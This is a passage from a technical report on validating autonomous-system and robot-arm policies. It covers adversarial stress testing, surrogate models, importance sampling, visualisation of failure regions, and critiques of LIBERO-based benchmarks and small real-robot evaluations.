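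The reward explains why a search for the likeliest failure found such unlikely ones. The adversary lost 5,000 points for every run without a collision, plus 1,000 for each unit of distance by which the vehicles missed each other. Noise like the sampler's, which causes a collision 3 per cent of the time, would average about −6,300 or less. Extreme noise that nearly always causes a collision earns around −2,900, so the adversary learns to produce it.

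Warner and colleagues class four of the sampler's nine collisions as unavoidable, because to avoid them the truck would have had to brake harder than its limit of 7 metres per second squared. On average, it first needed to brake that hard only 0.23 seconds before impact. The truck might have stopped if it had braked two seconds earlier, so these collisions are not necessarily unavoidable in Steinmetz and colleagues' sense.

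Neither method's coverage of the truck's failure region is known. At about 47 seconds per random run, two billion runs, as on the lander, would take about 3,000 years. By the rule of three, the 2,000 runs without a failure put the failure rate below 0.15 per cent under the assumed noise. Warner and colleagues based that noise on a worst case that the sensor specification would permit, not on measurements of a real sensor.

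### Surrogate models

A surrogate model is a formula, quick to compute, that uses the tests already run to predict the outcome from untested starting conditions. The usual choice is a Gaussian process, which bases each prediction on nearby results and gives an uncertainty that grows with distance from them.

In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) use a surrogate model to choose tests in rounds of three. The first test is where the surrogate's prediction is least certain, the second is at the predicted edge of a failure region, and the third is at a random start inside a predicted failure region. All three favour starts that are common in use, though this preference weakens for the first two with each round. After each round, they update the surrogate with the new results.

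The method was applied to a neural network that finds the runway in a landing aircraft's camera image. Each test is defined by two numbers, the angle of the approach and the distance to the runway, and counts as a failure if the network doesn't find the runway. Of 999 tests, 571 failed. Weighting the results by how common each approach is gave an estimated failure rate of 0.58 per cent. At that rate, 999 random tests would have found about six failures.

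They also left out the rules in turn on an artificial problem with two separate square failure regions and a budget of 90 tests.

| Rules in use | Error in the estimated failure rate |
|---|---|
| Edges only | 94% |
| Inside predicted regions only | 22% |
| Uncertain areas only | 4.4% |
| Edges and predicted regions | 25% |
| All three | 3.6% |

Without the rule for uncertain areas, the search tends to concentrate on one region and sample the other too little. Exploration alone did almost as well as all three rules together, although it found far fewer failures.

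Moss and colleagues computed the estimate for the runway network by adding up the weights of the failures that the surrogate predicted at 250,000 grid points, not directly from the 999 tests. If a failure region lies between the tests and the surrogate fails to predict it, it adds nothing to the total. Moss and colleagues also note that such a grid may not scale to more dimensions. With the same 500 values per axis, the 12 numbers that describe a driving track would require $2.4 \times 10^{32}$ predictions.

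The surrogate also gets worse, because it relies on having a test nearby. With 1,000 random tests in a square with sides of length 1, a new start is on average 0.016 from the nearest test. In a 47-dimensional cube with sides of the same length, that distance is about 2, and two random starts are only about 2.8 apart, so the nearest test is hardly more informative than any other.

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use the surrogate only to decide where to test. Their estimate counts real simulations with importance weights. They draw a share α of the starts from the region where the surrogate predicts failures, with density s(x), and the rest from ordinary use:

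$$q(x) = \alpha\,s(x) + (1-\alpha)\,p(x), \qquad \frac{p(x)}{q(x)} \le \frac{1}{1-\alpha}$$

Since q never falls below $(1-\alpha)p$, no start is much rarer in testing than in use, which limits the weight of any single failure. With α = 0.15, the largest possible weight is 1.18. Because this maximum is known, one can also calculate an upper bound on the failure rate for any number of tests, which the Clopper-Pearson formula can't provide when failures have different weights.

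This worked well for a car following another, where the failures form a thin region along the edge of the starting states that a simplified model had classified as safe. As the number of tests N grew, the gap between the upper bound and the true failure rate of 0.845 per cent shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, compared with $1/\sqrt{N}$ for random testing. The gain was small for a simulated quadrotor with 12 numbers in its starting state. After a million runs, the upper bound was 1.38 per cent, compared with 1.43 per cent from random testing and a true rate of about 1.37 per cent. The surrogate had missed some of the failures, and random testing already measures failure rates above 1 per cent well.

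### Slices and projections

A space with 47 or 400 dimensions can only be drawn in parts, for example as slices that vary two quantities and hold the others fixed. The box described earlier spans 86.3 per cent of every range. When a tester fixes 45 quantities at random values, the slice shows failures only if all 45 lie inside the box, which happens about once in 750 slices. Those slices show failure over three quarters of their area, and the rest show none.

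Slices can entirely miss failures that depend on many small contributions. On the simplified lander, a tester who varies two noise values and leaves the other 398 at zero would have to raise both to 50 standard deviations before a landing failed. The plot would show only passes, even though a steady error of a quarter of a standard deviation across all 400 values is enough to miss the pad.

A slice can also cut one curved region in two places and make it look like two regions. Bishop's slices of the reactor programs avoided empty plots because each passed through a known failure, but for the same reason they could not show how rare the failures were.

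A projection plots every failure by two of its coordinates and leaves out the rest. Every failure region appears in the plot, but separate regions can overlap and look like one, as may have happened in the Cart Pole plots. Dietrich and colleagues plot the quadrotor's failures in two dimensions related to height, where they cluster at low altitude near the edge of the permitted starting conditions. The same failures are scattered in the other dimensions. The plot is useful because the test oracle checks only height. If failure also depended on the roll angle, passes and failures would overlap in this plot.

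Principal component analysis automatically finds the directions along which the data vary most and projects the data onto them. For both the pendulum and the lander, the first direction separated Delecki and colleagues' generated failures into two groups, which correspond to the left and right failures from random testing. Warner and colleagues, who had no such check, analysed 300 collisions from adaptive stress testing. The first three components of the noise in the distance ahead explained only 40 per cent of its variance, so their plots omit most of the variation.

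They sorted these collisions into three failure modes with K-means, then turned each group back into one representative noise sequence. These sequences caused collisions in every scenario tested, which confirms that they are dangerous but doesn't show that safe sequences lie between them. K-means divides data into as many groups as the user requests, so the three groups are weak evidence for three separate failure regions, particularly since Warner and colleagues found that adaptive stress testing tends to repeat a single pattern.

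A tester can check whether two failures belong to the same region without a plot, by testing evenly spaced points on the straight line between them. If all the points fail, the two failures probably belong to one region. If some pass, the failures may be in separate regions or may be connected by a curved path. A hundred runs are enough for one line, whether the space has two dimensions or 400.

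## Robot arms tested from a few starting positions

Many policies for robot arms learn by imitation instead of from a reward. A person steers the arm through a task several times, and a neural network learns to reproduce the movements. A common type is the vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and returns arm movements. A start condition for such a policy includes the position of every object, the angles of the arm's joints and the view from the camera, which gives too many combinations to test on a full grid. On a real robot, someone also has to put the objects back by hand after every run, so testers often use only a few dozen starts per task.

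### The usual fifty starts

*LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) provides 130 simulated tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate, with 50 human demonstrations of each. A file for each task lists the objects, where they start, and their initial status. A run passes once every condition in the task's goal is true. Liu, Zhu and colleagues built LIBERO to study how robots learn one task after another, but it has since become the most common general test of vision-language-action models. Testers mostly use 40 of the tasks, in four groups of ten. The published code stores a fixed set of starts for each task, and the usual test is 50 runs per task, or 2,000 in total.

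Good policies pass about 97 per cent of these runs. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) criticize the test for repeating the training tasks with the objects moved so little that people can hardly see the difference. The 97 per cent may be a fair estimate for starting positions like those in training, but those positions cover only a small part of the table.

### Moving the objects

Zhou and colleagues moved the objects to new regions of the scene, keeping each task physically possible, and ran 50 tests per task. In separate tests, they left the objects in place and either reworded the instruction without changing its meaning or replaced the surroundings. The averages below cover all 40 tasks and were calculated for this report from the individual results.

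| Policy | Original | Objects moved | Instruction reworded | Surroundings replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 97% | 0% | 98% | 68% |
| π0 | 92% | 0.5% | 92% | 41% |
| π0.5 | 97% | 21% | 96% | 52% |

The 21 per cent for π0.5 is an average of very different results. It passed at least 88 per cent of runs on seven tasks, at most 2 per cent on 28, and somewhere in between on only five, so its failures were concentrated in particular tasks. If the starts were drawn at random from the new region, then on tasks where all 50 runs failed, the success rate across that region is below 5.8 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, which means that nearly all starts there lead to failure.

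These results still don't form a map of failures. All 50 starts for a task use the same new arrangement of objects, so the 2,000 runs are closer to 40 tests of position. Each task also has different objects and a different goal, so comparing a success on one task with a failure on another doesn't locate the boundary between success and failure. To look for that boundary, Zhou and colleagues varied how far they moved the objects. Success rates dropped to zero beyond 0.2 units for OpenVLA and π0, and beyond 0.4 for π0.5. Zhou and colleagues don't define the unit, but LIBERO's simulator works in metres, which would make these distances 20 and 40 centimetres.

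Some of the failures were certainly avoidable, because π0.5 did well on seven tasks where the other two policies failed every run with the same robot. On the tasks where all three policies failed, the only evidence that a better policy could succeed is that the testers designed the tasks to be possible.

Zhou and colleagues argue that the policies had memorised movements. When they removed the target object, or replaced the instruction with meaningless letters, the arm made almost the same movement. Memorisation would explain why rewording the instruction hardly mattered and why moving the objects hurt performance so much. This explanation fits π0.5 less well, since that policy did reach some of the moved objects.

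### Changing the arm, the camera and the light

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten policies with seven kinds of change, one at a time. They changed the arm's joint angles by a total of 0.1 to 0.5. If the unit is radians, the largest change is equivalent to turning all seven joints by about 11 degrees each. For the object layout, they either moved and turned the target or added distracting objects. They also placed the camera up to twice as far away, moved it around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees, or turned it by 2 to 10 degrees. The success rates for four of the policies, in per cent, were:

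| Policy | Original | Arm pose | Object layout | Camera | Wording | Lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 4.1 | 31.6 | 1.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 37.2 | 77.1 | 59.7 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 6.6 | 70.4 | 15.8 | 61.0 | 79.6 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 50.3 | 34.3 | 4.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 |

Only the arm pose and the object layout change the physical task. Moving the arm or the target object calls for different arm movements. If only the camera view, wording or lighting changes, the movements that worked before would still work, so a new failure is avoidable.

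The drop for π0 under a changed layout is far smaller than in the tests by Zhou and colleagues, where it almost never succeeded. Part of the reason is that the layout tests include distracting objects, which hardly affected π0. But if half the tests were of that kind and π0 had passed all of them, it would still have passed about 41 per cent of those with a moved target. The moves must therefore have been milder. (OpenVLA's original scores of 97 and 76.5 per cent also suggest that the two studies used different versions of it.)

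The original score matters when comparing policies. OpenVLA and UniVLA have similar success rates under changed layouts, but OpenVLA's is 45 percentage points below its original score and UniVLA's is 61 below. A later benchmark, *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), therefore measures each policy's change from its own score without disturbances.

Testing one change at a time can also understate the problem. In a further experiment with 2,000 runs per condition, OpenVLA-OFT passed 39.1 per cent of runs with a changed arm pose and 57.3 per cent with a changed camera. If the two effects were independent, it would pass about 22 per cent with both changes, but it passed 19 per cent. Several other pairs show a similar shortfall, so a tester can't work out the failures under combined changes from separate tests.

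#### Choosing the hard tests

Fei and colleagues turned their tests into a permanent benchmark, also called LIBERO-Plus. They started with 14,000 candidate tests, removed the ones that most or all of a group of existing policies had solved, balanced the kinds of change, and kept 10,030. Removing the easy tests makes differences between good policies easier to see, but the scores no longer estimate a failure rate over a stated distribution of starting conditions.

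The selection also puts the policies used for it at a disadvantage. Suppose an old and a new policy each fail from 20 of 100 starts, and their failures are unrelated. If the tester keeps only the 20 starts from which the old policy failed, the old policy scores zero on them, while the new one passes about 16. The selection for LIBERO-Plus was much milder. OpenVLA-OFT's score for arm pose fell from 37.2 to 31.9 per cent, and its score for lighting rose slightly.

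### Training on wider starts

To find out whether wider training helps, Fei and colleagues replayed LIBERO's recorded arm movements in altered scenes and kept the runs that still succeeded. This produced more than 20,000 new demonstrations with different cameras, lighting, backgrounds, wording, image noise and distracting objects. They left out scenes where the target or the arm had moved, because replay works poorly when the recorded movements no longer fit.

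After further training on this data, OpenVLA-OFT's score rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent for changed cameras, but only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent for changed arm poses. These results are consistent with thin training coverage as the cause of the failures, since the large gain came where the new demonstrations added coverage. The camera result is a fairly easy test of that explanation, because the new training views differed from the test views by only 5 degrees.

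*ΔWAM* (October 2026) complicates this explanation. It reports 87.8 per cent success on LIBERO-Plus overall and 96.2 per cent under changed arm poses, where no policy in the original study exceeded 46.2 per cent. The policy's final training used "the official demonstrations", which could mean LIBERO's own or the widened set that Fei and colleagues described. Neither set deliberately varies the arm's starting pose, so it seems that a policy can learn to correct for a different pose without demonstrations from such poses. The paper adds that its method does not by itself solve changes of viewpoint or large rearrangements of the scene.

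*Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) compares policies on the same 1,506 LIBERO-Plus tests, running each policy once per test. Because the starts are identical, a tester can compare two policies by counting only the tests that one passes and the other fails. With one underlying model, the new method passed 45 tests with a changed arm pose that the baseline failed, and the baseline passed 10 that the new method failed. If the two were equally good, a split this uneven would occur about twice in a million comparisons. With another underlying model, the method didn't improve results on changed arm poses, so the gain doesn't come from the method alone.

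### Maps of a tabletop

None of these benchmarks shows where on the table a policy succeeds. In *DemoGen*, Xue, Deng and colleagues (2025) mapped this for a simulated arm that has to press a button. They ran the policy once with the button at each of 441 points, in a 21-by-21 grid over an area of 30 by 40 centimetres. They repeated this for policies trained on demonstrations with different button positions, ranging from a single position to positions all over the area.

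The successes formed connected areas around the demonstrated positions. With few demonstrations, failures surrounded these areas, unlike on the lander's map, where small groups of failures lie in a square of successes. Nine well-spaced demonstrations produced an area of success much more than nine times as large as one demonstration did, so the policy could also handle positions between those it had seen. Adding demonstrations near the centre hardly moved the outer edge of the area. The areas shrank when the button was a quarter of the size.

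If the grid reached the edges of the area, its points were 1.5 and 2 centimetres apart, so any disc with a radius of at least 1.25 centimetres in which the policy always failed contained at least one tested point. The exact edges of a failing region are less certain, because the policy generates its movements partly from random numbers and a second run from the same point near an edge could end differently.

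#### The same test on hardware

Xue and colleagues then tested eight tasks on real robots. For the seven on a single arm, they chose test positions 15 centimetres apart and guided the arm through each by hand to make sure the task was possible there. They ran every combination of positions five times, 530 runs in total. Policies trained on one demonstration and two replays of it succeeded in 11.0 per cent of runs on average. After they generated artificial demonstrations for other positions, the average rose to 74.6 per cent.

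The 11 per cent depends mostly on the number of test positions. The policy passed 10.0 per cent of runs on a task with ten positions, 8.3 per cent with 12 positions and 6.3 per cent with 16. On all seven single-arm tasks, the score is what a policy would get by passing all five runs from the demonstrated start and failing every run from the other positions. Testing the same policy from twice as many positions would probably have halved the score.

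Similar caution applies to the 74.6 per cent figure, because the artificial demonstrations were for the same positions as the tests, with shifts of up to 1.5 centimetres. On a grid with 15 centimetres between points, the areas within those shifts cover only 4 per cent of the total, and the centre of each grid square is 10.6 centimetres from the nearest test position. The simulated maps suggest that the policy would succeed at some of these intermediate positions, but the hardware tests didn't include any. Success also fell with distance from the original human demonstration. Xue and colleagues attribute this to the single camera, which recorded only one side of each object, so the artificial images become less realistic as the object moves away from its original position.

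#### Failures at the edge of reach

*No Need to Look! Locating and Grasping Objects by a Robot Arm* (2025) describes an arm that finds objects by touch. In simulation, the arm tried to grasp a can at 256 positions, 4 centimetres apart, five times each. It succeeded in 83.1 per cent of the 1,280 runs. Most failures were close to the robot's base or around the edge of the workspace, where the arm can't always reach the can at the required angle. Training on more starting positions wouldn't help where the can is out of reach.

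Five runs are too few to estimate the success rate at any single position precisely. Four successes in five, for example, give a 95 per cent confidence interval from 28 to 99.5 per cent. The pattern is still convincing because neighbouring positions near the base and the edge gave similarly poor results.

Other studies collect enough data to map failures but publish only an average. *Learning to Grasp Anything by Playing with Random Toys* (2025) divides a real table into a 4 by 4 grid, with cells of 12.5 by 7 centimetres, tests each object once in every cell and reports the success rate over all 16. This average doesn't show whether the failures cluster in one corner or are scattered across the table. Publishing the 16 individual results would show this without any extra runs.

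### An early learned search

In *RoboFail*, Sagar and Senanayake (2024) trained an adversary to find changes to the scene that make simulated arms fail, instead of testing a fixed list of changes. The adversary chose from about 20 changes, such as a red cube or a green table. It earned 1,000 points if the arm then failed and lost a little if the arm succeeded.

They call the result a failure probability, but it is the probability that the trained search chooses a given change, and these probabilities always add up to 1. With 20 changes, an arm that fails under all of them could get 5 per cent for each, and so could an arm that fails once in a hundred runs under each. The numbers rank the changes for one arm and can't be compared with a measured failure rate. With so few changes, a tester could also measure the rates directly by running each change 50 times, or 1,000 runs in total. A learned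 search is more useful when the scene can vary continuously, though surrogate models are also an option then.

### Fifty runs on a real robot

*Copper-Policy* (2026) compares policies on a real robot that folds a towel, puts down a banana and stacks bowls. Each policy gets 50 runs per task, and all policies start from the same set of scenes. On the banana task, Copper-Policy succeeded in 48 runs, π0.5 in 47 and Fast-WAM in 30.

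Reusing the scenes is good practice for this purpose because no policy gets an easier set. Copper-Policy must have succeeded from at least 18 scenes where Fast-WAM failed, which is strong evidence that it is better at these starts. The one-run difference between Copper-Policy and π0.5 means very little. A list of the failed scenes would show whether the two policies fail from the same places, which the totals can't.

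In Toyota Research Institute's 2025 study, *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the people running the hardware comparisons did not know which policy was controlling the robot, and the policies ran in random order. This prevents testers from unconsciously giving a favoured policy easier placements, but it doesn't widen the range of starting positions tested.

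Some studies also report how uncertain their results are, given the number of runs. *ManipScope* (2026) gives a 95 per cent interval for every policy and task, based on 100 trials each. On one task π0 succeeded in 94 trials, with an interval of 87.5 to 97.2 per cent. On another it never succeeded, and the interval was 0 to 3.7 per cent. In *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024), Vincent and colleagues use a small number of runs to calculate a lower bound on the success of a policy trained by imitation. Like the Clopper-Pearson bound used for the lander, their bound assumes that the test runs are independent draws from the conditions it is meant to cover.

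#### What 48 out of 50 means

Suppose a tester draws 50 banana positions at random from the whole table and the policy succeeds from 48 of them. The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval for its success rate is about 86 to 99.5 per cent. The interval applies to the whole table, including positions the tester never tried, because every position was equally likely to be drawn.

Now suppose the tester reuses 50 fixed, hand-picked positions. The result may again be 48 out of 50, and the same formula gives the same interval, but that interval doesn't apply to the positions in between. Ten runs from each position might give 480 successes in 500 and a narrower interval of about 93.9 to 97.5 per cent, but at best this describes how reliably the policy succeeds from those 50 positions.

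As on the lander's grid, most of the failures could lie between the tested positions. A policy that succeeds only within 1.5 centimetres of each of the 50 positions in a 30 by 40 centimetre area would pass every test and still fail from at least 70 per cent of the area.

Random starts also become less informative if developers adjust the training until the failures at those positions disappear. The next score on them will probably be too high, as it is when developers choose a saved version by its test results. Developers can keep the old positions for comparing versions and draw 50 new ones when training has finished. At a minute per run, including the time to put the banana back, the new test would take less than an hour.
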